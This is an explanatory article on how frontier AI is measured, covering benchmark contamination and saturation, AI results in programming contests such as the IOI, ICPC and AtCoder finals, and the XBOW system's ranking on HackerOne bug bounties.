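# What contests, bug bounties, forecasting tournaments and freelance markets show about frontier AI

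## What makes a live platform different from a fixed benchmark?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. Developers and outside researchers measure them mainly with benchmarks, sets of test tasks that each new model attempts. Since about 2025, evidence has also come from platforms built for people. AI systems have entered programming contests, hunted for security flaws that companies pay outsiders to report, and competed in forecasting tournaments, and researchers have tried them on jobs taken from freelance marketplaces.

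A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed grading method that evaluators reuse for each new model. A *live platform* is a contest, tournament or marketplace where new tasks keep arriving and people compete for rank or money. Live platforms avoid some well-known faults of benchmarks but have their own, so a first place needs as much interpretation as a benchmark score.

### How a static benchmark works and where it misleads

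OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a fixed benchmark of 500 tasks that was for some time the standard test of AI coding. Each task starts from a real issue (a bug report or a request) in an open-source Python project. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to write a change to that code. Hidden tests then run automatically. They include tests that failed on the old code and must now pass, and tests that passed before and must still pass, to check that the change broke nothing else. The score is the share of tasks on which every test passes.

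*Contamination* means that a test task, its answer or a close variant reached the model before the test. Models are routinely trained on open-source code, so a benchmark made from it has an obvious risk of contamination. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for details they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task text. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on tasks from their training data, but did not quantify how much of the score this explains.

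Automatic tests can also grade badly. Engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task text never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Tests can also be too lenient. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the independent AI evaluator METR, four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project's code) reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and METR states its scores relative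 to that 68%.

OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, did not last long. The best models went from passing 23.3% of its tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted the recommendation. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the whole benchmark consists of broken tasks that the best model nonetheless passed. (Some of the tests let incomplete work through.)

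Even with perfect grading, scores on a fixed test tend to rise until they bunch near the top and the test can no longer distinguish one good model from another, which is called *saturation*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the difference that chance alone would produce), and used this ratio, $R$, to define a saturation index, $S = e^{-R^2}$. An index near 1 means that the gap among the top five is too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

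That count depends heavily on how the index adjusts for test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index treats a test of $n$ questions as though it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If a 400-question test has a best score of 90% and a fifth-best of 85%, the index is 0.79 with this discount, which counts as high saturation. Without the discount it is about 0.01, which means the test separates the models well. When Akhtar and colleagues checked the effect of this choice, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count. No index is needed to see that MMLU, a once-standard multiple-choice exam, is saturated. Several frontier models score above 90 on it, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked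 Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score.

A benchmark also needs tasks that people can grade easily and repeatedly, which shapes what it includes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about 81% relied at least partly on exact matching against a set answer, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model handles awkward ones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished freelance jobs and is about as close to real work as benchmarks get, but it leaves out projects that need human interaction.

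### Four kinds of live platform

In a programming contest, the organisers write new problems for each round, and a computer runs every entrant's program against test data. *Algorithmic contests* set problems whose answers are either right or wrong. *Heuristic contests* set problems that are too hard to solve perfectly, such as planning delivery routes, and rank programs by how good their solutions are. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs both kinds, and its human entrants range from students to professionals who solve such problems for industry. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the main contest for secondary-school pupils, and the ICPC is its counterpart for university teams. Entrants win medals, prize money or a public rating, depending on the event.

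In a *bug bounty programme*, an organisation offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its systems. The organisation decides which systems they may attack, but nobody sets a specific task, because nobody knows where the flaws are or whether there are any. Staff at the organisation, or at a platform such as HackerOne that runs programmes for many clients, check each report. A valid report can earn money and points towards a public ranking. An AI system from the company XBOW topped one such ranking in 2025. The human competitors are independent security researchers, some of whom make their living from bounties.

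In forecasting tournaments, entrants estimate the probability of future events. Organisers such as the website Metaculus write the questions and decide in advance what will count as a yes. The answer then depends on what happens, and is sometimes not known for months. Forecasters compete for rank and prize money. Most are volunteers from the public, but Metaculus also pays *Pro forecasters*, people with strong track records, to serve as a human comparison group for AI.

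On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, clients set the tasks by posting jobs and judge the results by accepting the work or sending it back. Self-employed professionals bid against each other for these jobs, and the winner earns a fee and a review that helps win the next one. Much of the evidence about AI comes from finished jobs that researchers collected from such sites, and the AI did not bid for new ones.

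### What a live platform can add

The clearest advantage of a live platform is its new tasks, because a model cannot have memorised a problem written after its training ended. Keeping a fixed test secret may be a poor substitute. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, although this is thin evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Contests with new tasks can still become saturated. This happens in an algorithmic contest when an entrant solves every problem, as an OpenAI system has done at AtCoder.

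On a live platform, people attempt the same tasks at the same time, so a system's score can be compared with theirs even though difficulty varies from one set of tasks to the next. At the IOI, the score needed for a gold medal fell from 438.3 points in 2025 to 361.12 out of 600 in 2026 (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). A system with 400 points would have missed gold in 2025 and won it in 2026. SWE-bench Verified, a fixed benchmark, has only one human repair for each task, so a score of 80% doesn't correspond to any particular rank among programmers.

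The judge on a live platform also usually has no stake in the model. A contest's grading software applies the same tests to every program, and a company that pays for security reports loses money whenever it accepts a worthless one. With benchmarks, developers often test their own models and choose which scores to publish.

Benchmark tasks also stay the same while the model works, and the text or files normally contain everything it needs. On a live platform, other people's actions can affect the result. A rival may report the same flaw first, the company may dispute that the flaw matters, or a client may change the brief halfway through. Programming contests are affected least, since rivals can raise the winning score but cannot interfere with each other's work.

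### Official entries, exhibitions and replays

"AI beats human programmers" can describe three quite different events. In each, the competitor is an *AI entrant*, meaning a model together with the software, budget and people around it.

An official AI entrant competes in the same ranking as the human contestants. In December 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI entered its system ALE-Agent in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 with AtCoder's special permission. It finished first, ahead of 804 people. The result is part of the contest's public record, as a poor one would have been.

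An *exhibition entry* runs beside a contest on the same tasks but outside the official ranking. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* page announces one, a "Human vs. AI" match with an OpenAI agent, which the agent won. Organisers and developers agree the terms of an exhibition between themselves, so these need closer scrutiny than the terms of an ordinary entry. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* mentions that OpenAI also sponsored the event. Ginsburg reports that a system run during the 2026 IOI, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human.

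A benchmark built from a platform's past tasks is a replay, with no live opponents. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problems from past AtCoder heuristic contests and supplies software that calculates where a program would have ranked. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but because the tasks are old, contamination becomes possible again. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* allows a rough comparison with live results. On the benchmark, ALE-Agent placed in the top 6.8% of human participants. In two live contests in 2025, it placed in the top 16% and the top 2%. The benchmark result falls between the two, but two contests are too few to tell whether it overstates the agent's live performance.

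### From a rank to a claim about usefulness

When an AI takes first place, readers are likely to conclude that the entrant performed well on those tasks, that the model therefore has a certain capability, and that the capability will be useful elsewhere. Each of these conclusions can be wrong independently of the others.

A rank depends on who else competes, the scoring rule and luck. ALE-Agent won contest 058, but the rating Sakana AI calculates from the agent's whole record would place it only 66th among AtCoder's active users. The rules may also differ between the AI and the people. Under the rules that AtCoder (2025) published six months before that contest, people could ask a chatbot for ideas or code, but could not have software generate large numbers of candidate programs and pick the best, which is how ALE-Agent works. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans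 generative AI, with narrow exceptions, in short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026, so an AI that wins one after that date will have beaten people who were allowed less AI help than earlier competitors.

An entrant's good result doesn't show what the model can do by itself, because the result can also depend heavily on the harness and test-time compute. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, repeats attempts and chooses among answers. *Test-time compute* is computing power spent while solving a task rather than while training the model. On the IOI 2025 problems, one of the models that Ginsburg describes scored 291 points by itself, below the gold threshold of 438.3, and 468 with a procedure that repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions. Whether that model is "at gold-medal level" therefore depends on the harness and the budget. ALE-Agent's victory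 took 4,773 calls to two models from rival companies and cost about $1,300, so it can't be credited to either model alone.

The ability is still real, since anyone with the same software and money could use it. A poor harness can also hide what a model can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suspect that the first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index understated the models, which had one hour per job and little of the relevant software. Capability must also be inferred, because it can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a standard from the social sciences, under which tests of the same ability should agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. A single contest win cannot meet that standard, but a run of good results across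 different contests might.

Concluding from a contest result that a system will be useful elsewhere is the largest inference, and ALE-Agent's early record shows that an ability may not carry over even to a similar contest. Sakana AI found that the 2025 version did well in four-hour contests but struggled in two-week ones and on problems that called for something other than simulated annealing, a common search technique. Outside contests, work seldom arrives as a complete problem statement. Brand and Burnham argue that the tasks in benchmarks of office and freelance work are so well defined and self-contained that even very high scores would not mean the automation of whole jobs. They would expect people to delegate more of the execution and spend more time on planning and checking. Contest problems are even more self-contained than those tasks. A bug bounty is closer to ordinary work, because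 the hunter has to decide where to look and the company has to care about what the hunter finds.

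## How well does AI do against the best human programmers in contests?

In 2024, OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). By the end of August 2026, AI systems had outscored the best human contestants on the 2026 IOI problems and in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, AtCoder's yearly championship in Tokyo. All three wins were outside the official rankings. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent took an official first place in December 2025, but in an ordinary four-hour contest rather than a championship.

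| Contest | AI entrant | AI's result | Best human result | Status of the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile | Gold | Outside the ranking |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 047 (May 2025) | ALE-Agent | 21st of over 1,000 | 1st | Official |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd | 1st, by about 9.5% | Exhibition |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Equal to 6th place | 1st | Separate online track |
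| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Outside the ranking |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google's Gemini | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 | Outside the ranking |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (December 2025) | ALE-Agent | 1st | 2nd | Official |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | 2nd | Exhibition |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | Exhibition |
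| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 points | 498.27 points | Unofficial and unsupervised |

### How algorithmic contests award points

An algorithmic problem statement fully specifies the input format, the required output, the maximum input size, and the time and memory limits. Contestants submit source code, and the contest's grading software runs it on hidden test inputs and checks the output.

Contest problems are often hard because the program must finish within a time limit. Suppose it has two seconds to find the two closest values among 200,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes about 20 billion comparisons, which is too many. If the program sorts the numbers first, the two closest values end up next to each other, and the whole job takes a few million steps. Problems at the top contests work the same way, except that an expert may need hours to find the fast method. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish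 programmer who competes as Psyho, describes the problems at AtCoder's algorithm finals as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, according to The Decoder.

Contests differ in how much credit they give for an incomplete solution. The IOI divides each problem into subtasks, such as one with small inputs that a slow program can handle, and counts a contestant's best score on each. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, three on each of two five-hour days, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. About half of contestants win a medal, with gold for roughly the top twelfth, silver for the next sixth and bronze for the next quarter.

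At the ICPC, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and the team that solves the most problems wins. A program that fails a single hidden test earns no credit. Ties go to the team with the lower total penalty. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission on that problem. On the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025), the winner, St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems in times totaling 1,278 minutes. Ten wrong submissions added 200 minutes, for a penalty of 1,478.

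AtCoder's algorithm finals are somewhere in between. Harder problems are worth more points, there is no partial credit, and a wrong attempt adds a five-minute penalty that matters only in a tie.

These details affect how much an AI entrant gains from making many attempts. The Nvidia system that Ginsburg describes works in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the harness groups similar ones together and submits one program from each of ten groups. The subtask scores that come back, along with a few of the earlier programs, go into the prompt for the next round. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the IOI's allowance exactly. On the IOI 2025 problems, the larger of Nvidia's two models averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. On the ICPC 2025 problems, where a wrong program brings back only a rejection, the same model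 went from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 and stopped improving after the second round. Ginsburg's explanation is that a bare rejection gives the model less to work with. (It's also possible that the remaining problems were simply too hard for it.)

The IOI's limit of 50 submissions per problem helps the AI more than it helps human contestants, who have the same limit but can't write 50 serious programs for each of three problems in five hours.

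### What a Codeforces rating means

A rank describes one contest. To compare people across contests, Codeforces, a website that runs frequent algorithmic contests, gives each contestant a rating based on the Elo system from chess. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With a lead of 400 points, this comes to $1/(1 + 0.1)$, or about 0.91.

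Codeforces treats a contest as though everyone had played a separate game against everyone else. A contestant rated 2,400 who faces 1,000 people all rated 2,000 should lose to about 91 of them and finish 92nd. If she comes 23rd instead, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the two ranks, 46, and calculates the rating at which she would have been expected to finish 46th, about 2,531. It then moves her rating halfway there, a gain of about 65 points, apart from small corrections that keep ratings from drifting across the site.

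A rating built up over many contests depends much less on luck than a single win does. But an AI model's "Codeforces rating" often comes from a replay of past contests rather than from live ones. The formula also can barely distinguish levels of skill once a contestant wins nearly every time, because it treats a narrow win the same as a wide one. Sakana AI wrote in 2025 that models were already on par with top human competitors on Codeforces-style tasks, where answers are either right or wrong, and that their performance was close to saturation. This was one of its reasons for turning to heuristic contests.

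### Algorithmic contests from 2024 to 2026

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022), an early system of this kind, generated many programs, filtered them and grouped them by behaviour to choose which to submit. OpenAI's system for IOI 2024 still relied on a model with extra training in coding and a procedure that engineers had built by hand for the contest. It finished at the 49th percentile, just below the bronze line. After the contest, OpenAI's o3 model passed the gold threshold on the same problems within the 50-submission limit.

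At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), OpenAI's system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants, with the same five hours a day and the same limit of 50 submissions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), OpenAI trained no model specially for the IOI this time and used a group of general-purpose models. That is arguably a bigger change than the jump in rank, since it suggests that the skill came from general progress in reasoning models rather than from preparation for one event. However, the models may still have trained on many contest problems.

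OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that its first answer was right for 11 of them and that the hardest took nine submissions. Eight wrong attempts would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's score, but the penalty matters only in a tie, and no team had solved more than 11. Rohaninejad also said that the system chose its submissions without a harness built for the contest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 produced the correct answers to 11 problems, and an experimental model selected them for submission and solved the last problem itself.

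Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems at the same finals in a combined 677 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The winner, St. Petersburg, solved eleven, and the runner-up, the University of Tokyo, solved ten with a penalty of 1,116 minutes.

The 2026 AtCoder finals were a harder test, because each division invites only 12 people, based on their results over the previous year, so all the human contestants are elite. Contestants in the algorithm division had seven hours to solve five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system, which had no internet access, solved all five. It solved A, B and C quickly, but after two hours and several attempts it had solved neither D nor E. It solved D after about three hours and E later.

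Without those extra hours, the system would have solved only A, B and C, for 3,300 points, and lost to the runner-up, who had 4,300. The runner-up's total is only possible with A, B and one of the two 2,500-point problems, D and E. No human solved E, so the runner-up must have solved D. That means a person solved a problem that took the AI hours, while no human solved C, which the AI had solved easily. (Some contestants may have skipped C because D was worth more.) Difficulty for the AI evidently doesn't quite match difficulty for people, even when the AI wins by a wide margin.

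Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problems his team had seen. In earlier contests the system had usually solved everything within an hour. He also said that six months earlier it could not have solved most of the 2026 problems. Dębiak noticed that earlier systems had solved a problem either quickly or not at all, while this one could work on a problem for hours and then solve it.

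The IOI, held in Tashkent in August 2026, had 375 contestants from 92 countries and territories (Zhong, *IOI 2026*, 2026). Xu Qiwen, a student at Nanjing Foreign Language School, won with 498.27 points (Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) has a short profile). Nvidia ran its system during the contest, before the problems were public, and scored 535.4. For the final round, Nvidia raised the number of candidate programs per problem from 200 to 1,000. The model wrote test inputs and a scoring script for each problem, and the harness used these to pick the ten best programs.

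Nobody from the IOI supervised the run, so we have only Nvidia's word that it kept to the contestants' limits. Nvidia plans to release the model and the software, which would let others repeat the test. Its team also ran the standard version of the method five times after the contest, and the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with a mean of 521.7. At least one of these runs would have finished just behind Xu. The live margin of 37 points is smaller than the gap between the best and worst of the five runs, so it is safer to say that the system beats the top human on average than that it does so reliably.

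There is no ICPC result for 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next World Finals as 15 to 20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

All of these entrants had hours to work and many chances to try again, and a model that gets neither can look much weaker. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each of several past IOI tasks, with its reasoning effort set to medium. On Prisoner Challenge, it scored 28.6 points above the average contestant and came within about 10 points of the average gold medallist. On both Message and Migrations, it scored lower than the average contestant and less than half the gold medallists' average. Its scores also varied far more from task to task than the average contestant's did.

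Newer models do much better on past problems. As of 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% on the fixed set of olympiad problems in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) benchmark, at roughly $5 to $7 per test. The benchmark is static and can no longer distinguish between the top models, but the scores suggest that olympiad-level performance no longer needs a specialized system.

### Heuristic contests

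A typical heuristic problem, from a 2021 AtCoder contest, is to choose 50 delivery orders out of 1,000 and plan the shortest route that serves them. There are about $10^{200}$ combinations, so no program can check them all, and nobody knows the best answer. AtCoder therefore runs each program on many inputs, scores how good each solution is, and adds up the scores.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) sets out the rules of the final. Contestants work on one problem and may resubmit without penalty, but only once every five minutes. The ranking during the contest is provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder runs each contestant's last valid program on a larger set of new inputs, so a program tuned too closely to the provisional inputs will drop in the final ranking. These rules make it hard for an AI entrant to win by submitting many programs, though it can still test as many as it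 likes on its own inputs before choosing one to submit.

OpenAI first attempted the final in 2025, when contestants had ten hours. Its model led for most of that time. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it started strongly, lost the lead for a while and caught up again, before Dębiak overtook it near the end. He finished with 1,812,272,558,909 points to the model's 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The AI still beat all the other finalists, who numbered ten according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), though other coverage implies eleven. Dębiak, who had once worked at OpenAI, had barely slept during several contests over three days.

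The difference of about 9.5% is hard to interpret because points in a heuristic contest come from a formula written for that one problem. With a different formula, the same two programs could have finished 2% or 50% apart. The final ranking and the course of the contest are more informative. The model led for most of the ten hours and lost to only one person, so it was roughly as good as the best people in the world at this kind of task, at least on that problem.

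A year later, OpenAI's system beat the human finalists by a wide margin. The 2026 final ran over two days with no submissions overnight, which should have made exhaustion less of a handicap for the people. The organisers had also picked a problem meant to suit humans, according to the newsletter article Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak said that the system had "completely demolished" the human finalists. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score, though he stressed how hard that is to estimate. AtCoder had offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" in each division for anyone who beat the AI and came first, but the organisers ended up giving OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

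The same article argues that this was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning a programming contest against top AI models. A heuristic final has only one problem, so its result would be weak evidence alone. Combined with the results of the algorithm final the next day and the IOI about a month later, it makes the prediction look reasonable for contests lasting from a few hours to two days. AtCoder's longest heuristic contests last two weeks, and there is no comparable result for those.

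### How ALE-Agent won contest 058

OpenAI has said little about how its systems work, beyond describing the one in the 2026 algorithm final as a model with a small harness that scales up test-time compute. Sakana AI has published much more about ALE-Agent, including logs from the contest it won, so that win is more useful for studying what an AI entrant does.

A version of ALE-Agent came 154th in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 046 and 21st in contest 047. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described common techniques for such problems. Sakana AI estimates that a person might revise a program a dozen times in a four-hour contest. An AI can make about 100 revisions, and ALE-Agent also produces hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. During contest 047, it replaced a slow score calculation with a quick statistical approximation. It also gave its search a wider range of changes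 to try, which moved it from 82nd place to 21st.

The harness made a large difference on ALE-Bench. ALE-Agent reached the top 6.8%, while models that only refined their own answers for four hours did about as well as the middle of the human field. ALE-Agent still sometimes failed to fix its own bugs, and it repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it underestimated how long its code would take to run. It also spent effort improving parts of a program that hardly affected the score.

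By contest 058, in December 2025, Sakana AI had added a way for the agent to learn during the contest. The process was a loop:

1. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, write many programs in parallel.
2. The harness tries out the programs and keeps the best ones.
3. A model summarises what worked and what didn't as a set of written insights.
4. The insights go into the prompts for the next batch of programs.

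The problem was about growing a business in which some machines produce apples, other machines produce those machines, and so on up several levels. The program has to decide which machines to upgrade, and when, over 500 steps to end up with as many apples as possible.

ALE-Agent's winning program first builds a plan with a *greedy* method, which takes whichever option looks best at each step. A simple greedy method would tend to neglect machines whose benefits come only much later. The agent's version presumably helped with this problem by giving some value to machines that are not yet running, a trick the agent called "virtual power". The program also adds some randomness so that it starts with a variety of plans.

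It then improves the plan by *simulated annealing*. The program makes a random change and keeps it if the plan gets better. If the plan gets worse by $\Delta$, the program keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that falls over time. With $\Delta = 10$, that probability is about 37% at a temperature of 10 and less than 1% at a temperature of 2. Early on, this lets the search get out of a mediocre plan that no single small change would improve, and later the program accepts almost only improvements.

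Yoichi Iwata, who oversees heuristic contests at AtCoder, said that small changes were not enough here. The main decision is which chain of machines to invest in, and changing one step at a time rarely gets from one chain to another because a half-finished switch is worse than either plan. ALE-Agent's program could also discard a large part of the plan and rebuild it with the greedy method in one move, and Sakana AI found that these large moves contributed a lot to the score. The agent also made the program faster, for example by calculating tables of values in advance, so that it could try more changes within the time limit.

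The agent made its first submission two hours into the contest and immediately took first place. It then traded the lead with a contestant called yosupo and regained it for good after about two and a half hours.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in these contests, had expected language models to find it difficult. He thought a high score would need insight from careful experiments with the greedy method. He didn't find that insight in the logs, and he still thought the humans had done better on that part. The agent had instead tried a vast number of promising variations and found a form of simulated annealing that he hadn't anticipated.

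The agent found a method that the problem's author had missed and carried it out better than any of the human contestants. Sakana AI presents this as proof that AI can make original scientific discoveries, which seems too strong. Iwata points out that yosupo's program, which came second, also used large changes to escape from poor plans, so at least one person had the same basic idea during the same four hours. Sakana AI says it does not yet know which parts of the agent's design contributed most to the win.

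### What contest problems leave out

Together, these results are strong evidence that the best AI systems, given a new problem with an exact specification, can devise and implement a method at least as good as what the best people find in the same time. The problems were new, and the opponents were among the best in the world. Several developers achieved these results with different systems, so the ability isn't peculiar to one lab's model. Ginsburg nonetheless cautions that the Nvidia team's findings may not carry over beyond competitive programming, and the contest format gives some reasons to take that seriously.

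Contest organisers decide in advance most of what a programmer at work would have to find out. In the machine problem, they specified what counts as a good plan, how long the plan should be and which costs to ignore. A factory manager who wants better scheduling has usually not decided these things, and may discover what matters only after seeing a schedule that neglects it. Heuristic contests are closer to industry than algorithmic ones, since some entrants, including Nochide, solve optimisation problems for a living. But that job also includes turning a client's situation into a formula, which the organisers do for contestants.

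Contestants also start from an empty file, while most software work means changing an existing program. That program may have hundreds of thousands of lines written by many people, and a change in one place can break something far away. ALE-Agent could fill its contest program with shortcuts that gained a little speed, because the program only had to run on AtCoder's test inputs and nobody would need to modify it. In a company's product, another programmer might have to understand those shortcuts two years later. A contest's hidden tests don't measure how easy code is to understand and modify, and neither did SWE-bench's tests in METR's study.

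Contests don't test such work, so a first place in one shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether AI is good or bad at it.

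## What did it show when an AI topped a bug bounty ranking?

Bug bounty programmes test some things that programming contests don't, because hunters get no problem statement. In June 2025, the startup XBOW announced that its AI system, also called XBOW, ranked first in the US on HackerOne. By then the system had produced nearly 1,060 reports. Of the reports they had decided on, organisations had accepted about half as new flaws. This is good evidence that an AI system can find real flaws in companies' systems. The rank is weaker evidence of exceptional skill, because hunters can earn HackerOne points with many ordinary finds as well as with a few outstanding ones.

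### How HackerOne handles reports and awards points

A report on HackerOne starts as "new". The staff who check it try to reproduce the flaw. If they succeed, the report becomes "triaged", which means that the organisation has accepted the flaw as real and still has to fix it. After the fix, the report becomes "resolved". HackerOne's *Report States* also lists several ways a report can fail. Each outcome can change the hunter's *reputation*, a points total that HackerOne uses for its rankings.

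| Outcome | What it means | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | The flaw is real | +7 |
| Duplicate | The organisation already knew of the flaw | +2, 0 or −5 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no genuine security flaw | −10 |

Hunters start with 100 points, according to HackerOne's *Reputation*. They gain 7 points when a report is triaged, but lose them if the organisation later closes it as anything other than resolved. A duplicate normally earns 2 points if the hunter filed it before the organisation fixed the flaw. Hunters lose 5 points for a duplicate if the first report was already public or was itself not applicable. They lose no points for a bad report they withdraw themselves.

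A bounty adds further points, depending on how it compares with the programme's other bounties. If a programme's bounties average $1,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $600, a bounty of $1,600 or more adds 50 points, and any other bounty above $1,000 adds 25. Bounties from $400 to $1,000 add 15, and smaller ones add 10. With the 7 points for acceptance, a report that earns a bounty in the top band is worth 57 points, fewer than the 63 for nine accepted reports with no bounty.

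This means vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing, can raise a hunter's rank considerably, though HackerOne's basic "Essential" type earns no points. Disclosure programmes probably also have more easy flaws left, since people who live on bounties have less reason to search them. Human hunters use them to climb the ranking too. In HackerOne's survey *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021), 57% of those who worked on disclosure programmes did so to build their reputation. The rival platform Bugcrowd counts only paid programmes in its ranking, and gives 40 points for a flaw in the most severe class and 5 for a minor one.

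HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* acknowledges that the points total sometimes hid the quality of a hacker's reports behind their quantity, and introduces two averages to correct this. *Signal* is the average number of points per report, excluding bounties, and runs from −10 to 7. *Impact* is the average number of points per bounty, and runs from 0 to 50. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Alice has a Signal of 4.6 and an Impact of 15.83, while Bob has 2.09 and 9.5. Her reports are therefore more often valid and tend to matter more. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins writes in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that the ranking XBOW topped used the points total. "Hackbot" is HackerOne's name for an AI system that hunts for flaws.

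### From 104 challenges to live targets

XBOW started with static tests. In July 2024, it reported that its system had solved 75% of 543 existing web security exercises (XBOW, 2024). Solutions to such exercises may be online, so the company also commissioned 104 new challenges from penetration testing firms, which companies hire to attack their systems and report weaknesses. XBOW gave the firms a list of the types of flaw to cover and left the design to them, according to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024). An attacker solves a challenge by capturing a hidden "flag", which shows that the attack worked.

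Five professional testers, from a junior to a principal with over 20 years of experience, had 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reported that XBOW and the principal tester, Federico Muttis, each solved 85%, or about 88 challenges. The second-best person solved 59%. Together, the five testers solved 91 challenges, only about three more than XBOW alone. XBOW took 28 minutes, presumably because it worked on many challenges at once. It beat everyone on the easy and medium challenges, but Muttis beat it on the hardest ones.

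This was a better comparison than most benchmarks offer because the challenges were new and the human testers were paid professionals, but the claim that the AI matched a "top" tester depends on one man's score. Every challenge also contained a planted flaw, while a live system may have none. XBOW later published the challenges and asked developers not to train on them, but they now carry the usual contamination risk of a static benchmark.

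The company then tried its system on open-source web applications, where it found previously unknown flaws. The system could read the source code of those applications. Security researchers asked how it would do on live systems without source code, and the company could test this through HackerOne.

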